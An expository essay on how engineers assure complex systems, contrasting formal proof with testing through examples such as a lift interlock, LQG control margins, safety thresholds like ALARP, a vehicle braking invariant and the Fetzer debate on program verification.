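# Formal and experimental approaches to assuring complex systems

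## What are the two ways of showing that a complex system can be trusted?

In engineering, assurance means giving people good grounds for believing that a system will behave acceptably in use. Engineers can do this in two ways. They can describe the system mathematically and prove that the description has the properties they want, or they can run the system, record what it does and generalise from the record. Proof gives certainty about the mathematical description, but engineers can use it only for what they can describe mathematically. They can test almost any system they can run, although testing always leaves some doubt.

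Most projects mix the two, and several methods lie in between. Menzies and Pecheur (2004), in *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence*, ranked the common methods by how conclusive their results are and how much expertise is needed to use them. Testing ranks lowest, followed by run-time monitoring, static analysis (examining a program's text without running it), model checking (searching every state a system can reach) and theorem proving. They warned that the ranking is a trend with exceptions. How much evidence of either kind a project needs also depends on whether its system must be the best possible or only good enough.

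### The lift door and the camera

Consider a lift that serves four floors. Each landing door has two sensors, one to detect whether the door is shut and one to detect whether it is locked, which makes eight yes/no signals. A ninth signal records whether someone has asked the car to move, and a tenth whether the lift is in normal operation or under maintenance. The ten signals have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. The interlock is the circuit that reads these signals and determines whether the motor may start. Assume that it has no memory, so its output depends only on the current signals.

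The European Union's *Directive 2014/33/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), which covers lifts, requires the interlock to stop the car from starting in normal operation unless all the landing doors are shut and locked. This rule is a specification, a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. Of the 1,024 states, 512 are states of normal operation. Only 2 of those have all eight door signals at "yes", so the rule forbids the motor to start in the other 510.

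A computer can check all 1,024 states in a fraction of a second. If the designer forgot to connect the lock sensor on the fourth floor, the circuit breaks the rule in exactly one state: normal operation, a request to move, every door shut, three doors locked and the fourth unlocked. A tester who tries 100 different states at random has about a 90% chance of missing this fault, while checking every state is certain to find it.

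The table of 1,024 states is a small formal model, a mathematical description of a system or its surroundings from which engineers can derive consequences. Checking the whole table against the rule is formal verification, a machine-checked proof or exhaustive check that a model or program meets its specification. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* that verification either shows that every possible run of the system meets the specification or returns a counterexample, a run that breaks it. For the faulty interlock, the counterexample is the single state with the unlocked fourth door, which helps the designer find the fault.

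Now suppose the manufacturer adds a camera to detect whether the doorway is clear before the doors close. Nobody has a formula for "clear". Even for a small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits, which is too many to check one by one. The greater difficulty is that, even with unlimited computing time, a checker would need a rule that separates images of clear doorways from all others, and anyone who had that rule would already have solved the problem of detecting a clear doorway.

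So the engineers photograph doorways containing a pushchair, a dog's lead, a child's hand or low sun on a steel floor, have people label each picture, and count the camera's mistakes. This gives them inductive evidence, which is support for a general claim drawn from observed cases, such as tests, trials or operation.

### Dijkstra's remark on testing

The best-known statement about the limits of testing comes from *Notes on Structured Programming*, where the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) wrote that program testing "can be used to show the presence of bugs ...". In the *Notes*, the line is a corollary to an argument about a piece of hardware, though people often repeat it as a slogan.

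Dijkstra's university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. The circuit accepts 2⁵⁴ different pairs of numbers, and each multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform only a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its working life, but its users needed every possible one to be right because nobody could know in advance which ones would come up. Testers could try only a sample, which might miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that nobody can convincingly demonstrate a mechanism's correctness while treating it as a black box, and that one has to reason from its internal structure. In *EWD268*, a short note that repeats this point, he wrote that a proof about a program should therefore rest on the program text alone.

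Taken literally, "never" is too strong. Hillel Wayne, a writer on software, points out in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that testing every input proves a function correct if it has finitely many inputs. The lift interlock is such a case. Dijkstra's point about structure still holds there, because the proof relies on the circuit having no memory, which no test from outside could reveal. A box that behaved correctly in all 1,024 states and then failed on its ten-thousandth start would pass the same tests.

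The first half of the remark deserves as much attention as the second. A post in Communications of the ACM calls the remark a fantastic advertisement for testing, because programmers want to find bugs, although finding bugs is not the same as verifying a program. A single failed test proves that a program does not always meet its specification, but even a million passed tests cannot prove that it does unless they cover every case.

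### Deduction and induction

The contrast between proof and testing reflects an older one between two kinds of inference. In a valid deduction, the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. The check of the interlock is a deduction from the circuit diagram and the rule, so its verdict is as certain as those premises. But the conclusion contains nothing that the premises did not already contain. It may still surprise the engineer who overlooked the missing lock sensor, even though the diagram showed the omission. The diagram does not show whether a sensor on the second floor has corroded and now always signals "locked". If that happens, the theorem about the model remains true, but the car moves with a door unlocked.

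Wongpiromsarn and colleagues likewise note that formal methods in general provide guarantees about the model, not the actual system. Dijkstra had already heard this objection from readers, who complained that his proofs assumed perfect arithmetic while real computers round numbers and store only a limited number of digits. He answered that a programmer should state the properties on which a proof relies. His proof of a program that finds the remainder when *a* is divided by *d* needs only exact whole-number arithmetic between 0 and 2*a*. Stating the assumption this way turns it into a requirement that the machine can be checked against.

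Finding out usually takes induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Its conclusions go beyond its premises, which is why engineers need it, and why it can mislead them even when every observation is accurate. Accurate test records led to a false expectation of how NASA's Remote Agent, a program that controlled the Deep Space One probe without help from the ground, would behave in flight. According to Menzies and Pecheur, the software was tested extensively for a year and then froze when it first took control in flight. Two of its concurrent processes had deadlocked through an unlikely coincidence of timing that had never occurred in the tests. Controllers reactivated the software two days later, and it met all its objectives.

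Statistics can be used to calculate how much confidence a given number of successful trials supports, but the calculation is valid only if the trials resemble actual use. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind describes an AI benchmark as a set of examples that stands in for all the inputs nobody could test, and argues that it has value only if it captures enough of the real setting. He cites image classifiers that recognised cows far more readily on grass than on a beach. A test set of cows in pastures would not have revealed this weakness. The lift camera could fail in a similar way if its makers tested it in a showroom and sold it to hospitals.

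Mathematical induction, despite its name, is a form of deduction. Dijkstra used it to reason about loops, the parts of a program that repeat. To prove that a property holds after any number of repetitions, even more than a computer could ever run, one shows that it holds before the first repetition and that if it holds after *N* repetitions, it also holds after *N* + 1. When a lift has made 10,000 safe journeys, no such proof links them to the next one, only the assumption that conditions stay much the same.

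### Verification and validation

Verification compares a system with its specification, while validation checks that a specification, model or finished system fits the real need and the real world. Course slides from UC Irvine, which take their definitions from a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm, summarize verification as "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?" Electropedia's *validation* (2024), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, calls for objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use, under real or simulated conditions.

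Suppose a passenger steps into the lift and the doors close on the lead of a dog still standing on the landing. Every door is shut and locked, so the interlock lets the car start. The interlock has met its specification, and an exhaustive check of the 1,024 states would confirm this. The fault is in the specification, which omits this hazard, and only someone who compares it with how people use lifts will notice.

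In *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019) call the written goal the "intended" purpose and the unwritten expectation behind it the "aimed" purpose. Developers turn the expectation into text, the text into a design and the design into code, and each step rests on assumptions that may not hold. They call the resulting mismatch the deductive gap, and consider it worse than a random hardware fault because it is systematic. A system can pass verification and still do harm whenever it meets a situation the developers overlooked.

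Validation can begin before a product is finished. NASA's software handbook applies it to the requirements, to check that they define the right behaviour. Writing requirements formally can help, because it exposes conflicts that people resolve without noticing. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues found such a conflict in Singapore's official driving handbooks. One handbook advises drivers to leave a metre when passing a parked vehicle, and another forbids them to cross a solid double white line. When a badly parked car blocks a narrow lane beside such a line, a driver cannot pass it and obey both rules. A human driver makes an exception, but for an automated vehicle somebody has to decide beforehand which rule takes priority.

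The distinction between verification and validation differs from the one between proof and testing. A test can verify or validate a system, depending on whether the tester compares the result with a document or with what people need. Formal verification always requires a written specification, so it cannot by itself show that the specification was right.

For that reason, engineers who need to justify a whole system often assemble an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptable for a stated use. For the lift, they might argue that the public can safely use it in a particular hospital. The exhaustive check would support their claims about the interlock's logic, inspections would support those about the sensors, and trials would support those about the camera. The engineers would also have to explain why these parts together are enough.

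### What makes a system complex

In assurance, a system is complex to the extent that people struggle both to model it accurately and to sample its behaviour fairly. One cause is a large number of parts. Dijkstra reasoned that if each of *N* components has a probability *p* of being correct, the whole program is correct with a probability of something like *p*ᴺ. If a program has a thousand components that are each 99.9% likely to be correct, it has only about a 37% chance of being correct.

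Parts that work separately can also fail when combined. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe an autonomous vehicle with a path planner, a safety system that brakes when the vehicle strays from its path towards an obstacle, and a steering controller that limits how fast the wheels turn at low speed. Each is simple to build alone. On a tight turn beside a concrete barrier, the steering limit makes the vehicle run wide and the safety system brakes. The lower speed tightens the steering limit further, and the vehicle can stutter in the middle of an intersection. Analysis traced the problem to an unlucky choice of parameters in an otherwise sound design.

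The surroundings may be open, meaning that nobody can list in advance everything that matters in them. What matters also depends on the design. Poddey and colleagues note that metal structures affect a vehicle that uses radar, while heat radiation may be irrelevant until someone fits a sensor that responds to it. Open surroundings also change after the system is released, so a representative sample can become unrepresentative.

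Learned components, such as the neural network that would probably interpret the lift camera's images, pose a different problem. Engineers have a complete mathematical description of the network, which they never have of a physical object. But according to Nguyen, the description is too complicated for researchers to predict much from it using theory, and they have no generally reliable way to tell when an input differs too much from the training data. Proof is also limited because no procedure can decide every question about every program.

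Finally, people adapt to the systems they use. Passengers who learn that the camera reopens the doors may start putting an arm between them as they close. A technician tired of false alarms may bypass a sensor. In both cases the system changes the behaviour that its designers modelled or observed, so the earlier evidence becomes somewhat less reliable.

Poddey and colleagues infer that a complex system in an open setting will never be entirely free of risk. Developers should aim for a system without unreasonable risk, they argue, and should continue to validate it after release. Proof and testing contribute to that aim on different terms:

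| | Proof from a formal model | Testing and observation |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A precise specification and a model that people or machines can analyse | A system or prototype to run, a way to recognise a wrong result, and cases that resemble real use |
| What it concludes | Every behaviour of the model meets the specification, or a counterexample shows one that does not | The system met the standard in the cases tried and will probably do so in similar ones |
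| How it fails | The specification omits something important, or the real system departs from the model | An untried case turns out differently, or conditions change after the trials |

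## Must a system be the best possible, or only good enough?

Poddey and colleagues ask developers for a system without unreasonable risk, rather than the safest system anyone could build. These demands require different evidence. A system meets an optimality criterion only if no alternative does better on a stated measure, such as journey time or energy use. It meets a sufficiency criterion if its performance or risk meets a stated threshold. If a hospital asks for a lift that reaches the fourth floor within 20 seconds, a lift that takes 18 seconds is sufficient, even if another design would take 15.

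Engineering has no standard vocabulary for "best possible" and "good enough". Rinard (2012), in *Obtaining and Reasoning About Good Enough Software*, classifies programs as acceptable or unacceptable, where most programmers would say correct or incorrect. Safety regulators speak of tolerable risk. Marks (2012), in *Analysis and Synthesis*, uses "sufficiency" in the logician's sense. A simulation that reproduces some behaviour shows that its assumptions are sufficient to produce it, whether or not the result is good enough for anyone's purpose. "Optimal" is used even more loosely. Some engineers reserve it for designs proven to be the best possible, while others apply it to the best of the few designs they tried.

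### Satisficing

The American social scientist Herbert Simon did much to shape the modern form of the idea that a sensible person might settle for less than the best. Economists of his day assumed that a decision-maker knows every alternative, can work out the consequences of each, and picks the one with the highest value. In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon objected that there was no evidence that people perform such computations in complex situations.

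One of Simon's examples is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. A simple rule is to take the first offer that reaches the acceptable price. Simon himself raised the objection that any rational seller prefers $25,000 to $16,000, even though both are satisfactory. He answered that the seller may never have both offers to choose between. Even if the seller does, the extra money may matter so little that treating all satisfactory prices alike is a fair approximation.

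Simon called this way of choosing satisficing, and borrowed the term "aspiration level" from psychology for the threshold. In a companion paper of 1956 he argued that living things in general adapt well enough to satisfice but do not usually optimise. Satisficing can save a great deal of work. Simon estimated that in the middle of a chess game, eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. When he searched only for a move that leads to a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each of the two positions he tried.

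Satisficing can include optimisation. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) distinguished two ways to satisfice. A planner can find the optimum for a simplified world or a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one, and neither way is better in general. Simon had used the first himself in a study of how a factory should adjust production and staffing when demand fluctuates. The full problem was too hard to compute, so he and his co-workers assumed that every cost grows with the square of some quantity. This gave them a simple formula that was optimal under that assumption and at best satisfactory in a real factory.

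### What a proof of optimality has to cover

Suppose a technician has to leave a depot, service the lifts in 20 buildings and return. There are about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ different round trips, if a route and its reverse count as one. A computer that measured a billion of them every second would need almost 39 years to measure them all. The technician's company tries a few million routes, and the shortest is 105 km long. This experiment ranks only those routes, and any of the others might be shorter.

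To say how good 105 km is, the company needs an argument that covers every route at once. One such argument starts from the two legs that every route has at each stop, one arriving and one leaving. The company adds up the two shortest possible legs at each stop, including the depot, and halves the total because each leg touches two stops. The result is a lower bound, meaning that no route can be shorter. If the bound is 100 km, the best route is between 100 and 105 km long, so the company's route is at most 5% longer than the best. It may be the best, but proving that would require raising the lower bound to 105 km.

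Now suppose that the technician's electric van can cover 110 km on one charge. The 105 km route meets this threshold, and the company can show this without the lower bound, either by adding up the 21 legs on a map or by driving the route and reading the odometer. Engineers can check a threshold by measurement because it concerns only the system in front of them, whereas a claim that the system is optimal also covers every alternative, including those that nobody has built.

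The two claims also react differently to mistakes in the map:

- If every real distance is 6% longer than the map shows, the route is 111.3 km and the van runs out of charge. The route is still within 5% of the best, because all the others have grown in proportion.
- If roadworks add 4 km to one leg of the route, its length rises to 109 km and the van still gets home. The bound of 100 km still holds, since no road has become shorter, but it now shows only that the route is within 9% of the best.
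- If the map omits a new tunnel that the route does not use, the van still covers 105 km and meets the threshold. But the best route may now be only 80 km long, and the claim to be within 5% of it is false.

Whether the van meets the threshold depends only on the roads it uses, and the 5 km of slack can absorb small errors, but whether its route is near the best also depends on roads the technician may never drive on. Proving that a plan is optimal also takes a long time. A reader who had worked on similar scheduling problems commented on a blog post discussed below that finding a nearly optimal plan is often orders of magnitude faster than proving one optimal.

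### An optimum holds only within its model

Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, a standard method for designing feedback controllers, is a famous example of how an optimum can fail when its model is only slightly wrong. The method assumes that the machine's behaviour is linear, that the penalty for a deviation or a correction grows with its square, and that random noise with a bell-curve distribution disturbs both the machine and its sensors. Engineers can then calculate the controller with the lowest average penalty. Simon used the same squared form to simplify his factory's costs.

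Engineers also want to know a controller's gain margin, which is how much stronger or weaker than modelled the machine's response to a command can be before small deviations grow instead of dying away. If the controller can observe the machine's full state exactly, the optimal design is guaranteed to remain stable even if the response is little more than half as strong as modelled, or many times stronger. In LQG control, however, the controller has to estimate the state from incomplete and noisy measurements. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that the optimal design then has no guaranteed margin.

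He proved this with a counterexample that has only two state variables. Let *m* be the real strength of the machine's response divided by its modelled strength, so that *m* = 1 if the model is exact. Let *q* be the weight that the designer puts on deviations and *σ* the strength of the noise acting on the machine, and define

*f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*) and *d* = 2 + √(4 + *σ*).

The system can be stable only if 1 + (1 − *m*)*df* is positive, which means that *m* must be less than 1 + 1/(*df*). Because *f* and *d* are always greater than 4, a response 6.25% stronger than modelled makes the system unstable whatever values the designer chooses. If *q* and *σ* are both 60, then *f* and *d* are both 10, and a response 1% stronger than modelled makes it unstable. Larger values of *q* and *σ* shrink the margin towards zero.

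The optimality theorem still holds, because it concerns a model in which *m* is exactly 1 and the cost that the controller minimises includes no penalty for being wrong about *m*. The counterexample shows that designers have to check the margins of each LQG controller, not that every one is fragile. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, note that control theorists went on to develop more robust methods, although some systems are not robust under any controller. They also proved a lower bound on how far, on average, a controller learned from recorded data will fall short of the optimum, whatever the learning algorithm. For a variant of Doyle's example, the bound shows that learning to control a fragile system can require a great deal of data.

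The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, limit what anyone can claim for a method of searching for good designs. Wolpert and Macready proved that all search methods that never repeat a test do equally well when averaged over every possible assignment of scores to a finite set of designs. For example, if two designs can each pass or fail a test, there are four possible combinations of results. A search that starts with design A finds a pass on its first test in two of the four, and so does a search that starts with design B.

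An engineer who claims that one search method is the best therefore has to specify the problems for which it is best. The theorems still allow some methods to be better than others in practice, because real problems are not an even sample of all possible assignments of scores. For instance, similar designs usually perform similarly, and a search method can take advantage of that. The theorems also allow a proof that one route is the shortest on a given map, since such a proof concerns a single problem. They do not affect the use of a threshold either, because a design that passes is good enough however the engineers found it.

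### Four kinds of claim

Engineers can use either proof or measurement to support either criterion, which gives four kinds of claim. Two of them occur together at LIGO, an American observatory that detects gravitational waves by measuring tiny changes in the distances between suspended mirrors. Each detector has more than 300 controllers, which add noise that can hide faint signals. Engineers have mostly designed these controllers by hand, so each one in use is the best found so far. MacMillan and McCuller (2026) observe in *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* that, without a lower bound on the noise, either experience or exhaustion determines when engineers stop improving a controller.

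MacMillan and McCuller calculated the optimum for one of the loops that keep the mirrors aligned. Their result is proved optimal for the model and noise measures they chose, and engineers can use it to see how much improvement is still possible. As Doyle's result suggests, optimal solutions for these detectors tend to lie at the edge of instability. So they set a threshold for acceptable stability margins and looked for the lowest noise among the controllers that met it. Astronomers have good reason to want the optimum, because further sensitivity is always useful. The rate of detections grows with the cube of the distance at which the instrument can detect a source, so a 10% increase in that distance yields about 33% more detections.

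Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog at Columbia University, objects to calling a setting "optimal" just because it scored highest in an experiment. She argues that a different setting might score highest if the experimenters collected their data again, so the result is not a stable property of the process that produced it. One commenter replied that the lack of an absolute optimum hardly matters if the data represent the population and the errors stay within the required level. That reply is sound, but it supports only the claim that the setting is good enough.

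The control of wing rock, an unwanted rolling oscillation that can affect aircraft flying nose-high, provides an example of a proved threshold. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) compares two controllers. For one, a theorem guarantees that the aircraft stays stable at every design point even if its response to the controls falls to nearly half its modelled strength or rises without limit. The other has equally large margins in the case analysed, but they come from a calculation for that design, and no theorem extends them to the other design points.

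Nuclear engineering has an example of a measured threshold. A reactor's protection system must shut the reactor down when something goes wrong, and its probability of failure on demand is the chance that it fails when a randomly chosen real situation requires it to act. Rushby (2009) writes in *Software Verification and System Assurance* that engineers can use random testing to measure software failure rates down to about one in 10,000, and that they have assessed a reactor protection system this way. The tests must follow the operational profile, which describes how likely the system is to meet each situation in actual use. Ashmore (2014) dates such estimates for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, to the 1990s in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*.

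| Claim | Example | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Proved optimum | Calculated controller for a LIGO alignment loop | A mistake in the proof, or a modelling error that changes which design is best |
| Proved threshold | Stability margins of a wing-rock controller | A mistake in the proof, or a modelling error larger than the margin |
| Measured threshold | Failure rate of reactor protection software | Real demands that differ from the tests, or an unlucky sample |
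| Measured best so far | Hand-tuned LIGO controller | A single better design |

Most formal safety proofs show that a system meets a threshold, not that it is the best possible. The exhaustive check of the lift interlock shows that the motor cannot start in any of the 510 forbidden states. An interlock that never let the motor start would pass the same check, even though the lift would not work. Designers sometimes optimise a safety system, as they did with the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X, but they still need separate evidence that the optimised design is safe enough.

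Engineers can prove that a deliberately inexact program is good enough. Rinard describes programs that skip some repetitions in a slow calculation to save time or energy. For some of these programs, he and his colleagues proved that the probability of the error exceeding a stated limit is below a stated value. These guarantees cover every input, given the assumptions about how the inputs vary.

Proving that a design is optimal does not always prove that it meets a given threshold. *Safe Stabilizing Linear Feedback* (2026) identifies the optimal controller among the linear ones that always keep a system within safe limits. The proof does not establish the usual stability margins, so a separate result constructs a controller that has them.

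### Where thresholds come from

The best-known threshold in safety engineering is aviation's limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Rushby derives it from the exposure of a fleet. A catastrophic failure is one that prevents continued safe flight and landing, and American guidance requires such failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole working life of all aircraft of one type. Take a type with 100 aircraft, each of which flies 3,000 hours a year for 33 years:

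100 × 3,000 × 33 = 9.9 million, or about 10⁷ flight hours.

Suppose that analysts find ten potentially catastrophic failures in each of ten subsystems, which makes 100 in all. If the fleet is to fly for 10⁷ hours without any of them, each can have a probability of no more than about

1 / (10⁷ × 100) = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The derivation supports little more than the order of magnitude. If all 100 failures occurred at exactly this rate, the fleet would suffer one catastrophe on average during its life, and would have only about a 37% chance of suffering none. By the same reasoning, a type with 1,000 aircraft would need a limit ten times stricter. The guidance presents the figure as an aid to engineering judgement. It allows less serious failures to be more frequent, with a limit of about one in 100,000 flight hours for those it classes as "major". No one could run a test long enough to measure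 a rate of one in a billion directly.

British safety law requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The people responsible for a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Suppose that a lift has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing someone, that an extra sensor would halve this chance for 25 years, and that the authorities value preventing a death at £2 million. The sensor would then be worth about £2,500. If it costs £200, the owner should fit it. A new lift shaft that had the same effect but cost £100,000 would be grossly disproportionate. If the sensor costs £5,000, the case is arguable, because the owner can reject it only if the cost is grossly, and not just somewhat, out of proportion to the benefit.

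ALARP lies between the two criteria. It sets no single number and requires owners to look for better alternatives, as an optimiser would, but they can stop when improvement becomes too expensive. To apply it, they need to know where their risk comes from. Ashmore gives the example of a system that fails if part C fails, or if a software component and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup has a failure rate of 10⁻² and part C has one of 10⁻⁵. If analysts assign the software an implausibly low rate, such as 10⁻³¹, they will conclude that nearly all the risk comes from part C and spend their money there. But if the evidence supports a rate of only 10⁻² for the software, the two components fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times that of part C, and even a perfect part C would remove only about 9% of the risk.

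For automated vehicles, people often propose the threshold "safer than a human driver", which leaves open which driver, on which roads and by what measure. An average that includes drunk and exhausted drivers is easier to beat than the record of attentive ones, and a vehicle might have fewer crashes than people do but more deaths. The choice of roads can also change the result. Suppose that human drivers crash once per million kilometres on motorways and four times in cities, and drive equally far on each, so that their average is 2.5. An automated vehicle that uses only motorways and crashes 1.5 times per million kilometres beats this average, even though it crashes 50% more often than people do on the same roads.

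### Thresholds that are too low or measure the wrong thing

A seller who follows Simon's rule may accept $15,000 for a house when others on the street sell for $25,000. Critics of safety thresholds similarly object that a system can meet a threshold and still be less safe than it could be, and add that the company that pays for meeting the threshold often has a say in setting it. Part of the answer is in Simon's lecture, where he observed that aspiration levels rise when good alternatives are plentiful and fall when they are scarce. Regulators can tighten a threshold as technology improves, and ALARP requires owners to go beyond any fixed limit while improvement is cheap. But a manufacturer in difficulty may also lower its aspirations, which is a reason to let someone else set the threshold.

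A threshold that measures the wrong thing is harder to guard against. Rushby judges that the main source of failure in safety-critical systems seems to be software built to the wrong requirements. The lift that started with a dog's lead caught in its doors had the same kind of fault. Demanding the optimum would not solve this, because an optimum also depends on the chosen measure, and optimising tends to worsen whatever the measure leaves out. If a hospital programs its lifts to minimise the average waiting time, the best schedule may leave patients on a quiet top floor waiting for ten minutes. A second requirement, that nobody waits longer than two minutes, would prevent this, but only if someone foresees the problem.

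## What can a proof establish, and where does proof stop?

Engineers can prove that a controller meets a threshold, such as the rule that a vehicle must never hit an obstacle in its path. For a single vehicle on a straight road, the proof takes half a page. It has the same main features as proofs that run to thousands of pages, and it can go wrong in the same places.

### A proof that a vehicle can always stop

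Let *v* be the vehicle's speed, *d* the free distance between its front bumper and a stationary obstacle, and *b* the rate at which its brakes reduce its speed. A vehicle that brakes steadily stops after *v*/*b* seconds. Its average speed on the way is *v*/2, so it travels *v*²/(2*b*). It can stop in time if this distance is no longer than *d*, which means that

*v*² ≤ 2*bd*.

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with brakes that slow the vehicle by 5 m/s every second, it needs 400/10 = 40 metres.

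The engineers want this condition to hold throughout the journey. They can show that it does by proving that it is an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true whatever the system does next. The proof deals in turn with everything the vehicle can do:

- When the vehicle stands still, *v* is 0 and the condition holds, however close the obstacle is.
- While the vehicle brakes, *v* falls at the rate *b* and *d* falls at the rate *v*. Both sides of the inequality therefore fall at the same rate, 2*bv*, and the margin between them does not change. If the condition held when the brakes came on, it holds until the vehicle stops.
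- Suppose that the controller makes a decision every *T* seconds and that the engine adds speed at the rate *a*, or at the rate 0 if the vehicle is cruising. By the next decision the speed will be *v* + *aT*, and the vehicle will have covered *vT* + ½*aT*². The controller may therefore accelerate or cruise only if (*v* + *aT*)² ≤ 2*b*(*d* − *vT* − ½*aT*²). Otherwise it must brake. The margin only shrinks during the interval, so if the condition holds at the end, it held all the way through.

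Since *v*² cannot be negative, the condition also keeps *d* from becoming negative, so the bumper never passes the obstacle. If *d* shrinks to zero, *v* must be zero too, so at worst the vehicle touches the obstacle as it comes to rest. Because the controller looks ahead, it requires more free road than the 40 metres before it lets the vehicle speed up. If it decides every half-second and the engine adds 2 m/s every second, a vehicle at 20 m/s needs a little over 54 metres.

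This is the same kind of induction that Dijkstra used for loops. The hard part is often finding the invariant. The requirement that the vehicle has not yet hit anything is too weak to serve as one, because a vehicle heading for a wall one metre away at 20 m/s meets it and then breaks it a twentieth of a second later. The engineers need a stronger condition that stays true once it holds, and the requirement seldom includes one.

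Now suppose the road is wet and the brakes slow the vehicle by only 3 m/s every second. It needs 400/6, or about 67 metres, to stop from 20 m/s. A controller that still assumes dry-road braking may wait to brake until the obstacle is 40 metres away, and the vehicle will then hit it at about 12.6 m/s (46 km/h). The theorem does not apply here because one of its premises is false.

The engineers could repeat the proof with *b* = 3 as the weakest braking they expect. The new proof would also cover dry roads, because the margin grows whenever the real braking is stronger than assumed. But the vehicle would keep unnecessarily long gaps in good weather, and the proof would still not cover ice, where stopping at 1 m/s² would take 200 metres. Only measurements of tyres and roads can show which value is realistic.

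### Model checking and theorem proving

Engineers can have a computer check such arguments in two main ways. One is to use a model checker, which starts from every state in which the system can begin, follows every step it can take and looks for a state that breaks the specification. Here the engineers would first have to make the number of states finite. They might round speeds to whole metres per second from 0 to 30, and distances to whole metres from 0 to 200, which gives 31 × 201 = 6,231 states. If they had forgotten the controller's test before accelerating, the model checker would return a run in which the vehicle speeds up and hits the obstacle. The result covers only the rounded model, so the engineers have to round speeds up and distances down to err on the safe side.

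Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, says the advantages of model checkers include that they run automatically and that most people can grasp the idea of checking every state. He cites a team that translated parts of the British Rules of the Air into formal properties and used a model checker to check the program that made decisions for a pilotless aircraft. The check showed that the program's decisions met the requirements for human pilots.

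Theorem proving works on formulas instead of individual states. The half-page proof above covers every speed, distance and braking rate, which no list of states could do. Engineers can write such a proof in a formal language and have a program called a proof assistant check each step. Luckcuck describes a proof for a ground rover that must avoid both moving and stationary obstacles. The proof uses a logic that combines a controller's separate decisions with the continuous motion between them. A tool found 85% of the proof steps automatically, and people supplied the rest. Luckcuck warns that theorem proving may be harder to learn than model checking, and its results harder to explain to people without a mathematical background.

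### How a proved system can still fail

Suppose that a manufacturer has proved the braking controller correct with one of these tools. The vehicle could still crash for any of the following reasons:

- The requirement mentions only stationary obstacles, and another car is coming the other way.
- The engineers defined *d* as the distance from the sensor, which sits two metres behind the front bumper.
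- One assumption sets the vehicle's speed at 1 m/s or more at all times, while another implies that braking reduces it to zero. Logic allows any conclusion at all to follow from a contradiction, including the conclusion that a controller that never brakes is safe.
- The road is wet.
- The proof concerns exact numbers, but the program rounds them, or a programmer copied a formula wrongly.
- The proof tool has a bug and accepted an invalid step.

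Rushby ranked these hazards, leaving out wrong requirements because they would invalidate the safety argument for the whole system, not only its software. Of the rest, he worried most, from experience, about requirements, designs or assumptions translated wrongly into formal language. Next came gaps in what the proof covers, such as the step from a verified design to the program that runs. Flaws in the proof tool came a distant third, although non-specialists usually worry about them most.

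Rushby had some evidence for this order. Researchers mechanically checked a number of specifications written in the formal notation Z that had never been tested by machine, and found flaws in most of them. Rushby recommends that engineers challenge a specification by trying to prove things that should follow from it and checking that they cannot prove things that should not. For example, they could try to prove that a vehicle with a kilometre of free road can reach 10 m/s. If the proof fails, they may have specified a vehicle that never moves. They can rule out contradictions among their assumptions by constructing an example that satisfies all of them.

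A proof tool is sound if whatever it reports as proved is true of the model. Designers protect soundness by keeping the critical part of the tool small. In one family of proof assistants, every proof must pass through a kernel that applies only a few basic rules. The kernel of HOL Light, which belongs to this family, has about 400 lines and has been proved sound using a stronger version of HOL Light. The stronger version was necessary because, by a theorem of Kurt Gödel, a sound prover of this kind cannot prove its own soundness. Rushby knew of no case in which a false result from a major tool had been used elsewhere.

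Many projects share a single proof checker, so it may be worth far more human scrutiny than any one of them could provide. McCarthy (1989) gave this practical answer in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* to the objection that every checker needs another checker to verify it.

### Fetzer's argument and the replies

In 1969 the British computer scientist Tony Hoare wrote that people could in principle deduce everything about a program, including the consequences of running it in any given environment, from its text alone. The philosopher James Fetzer disagreed in his 1988 paper *Program Verification*. He argued that people can prove facts about an algorithm by deduction because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a machine is a physical process, and people can learn how physical things behave only from experience. He concluded that, even in theory, verification could not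 be a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance.

In an angry response to Fetzer's article, *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and colleagues (1989) accused him of attacking a "straw man", since he had cited no published claim that verification gives an absolute guarantee about a program on real hardware. They added that his argument would apply equally to any research that analyses programs without running them. Fetzer replied that he had found the claim in the work of Hoare and Dijkstra, even if they had not used those words. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but cannot apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which can apply to them but is not conclusive. He also denied having called verification useless, and wrote that people should pursue it without the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

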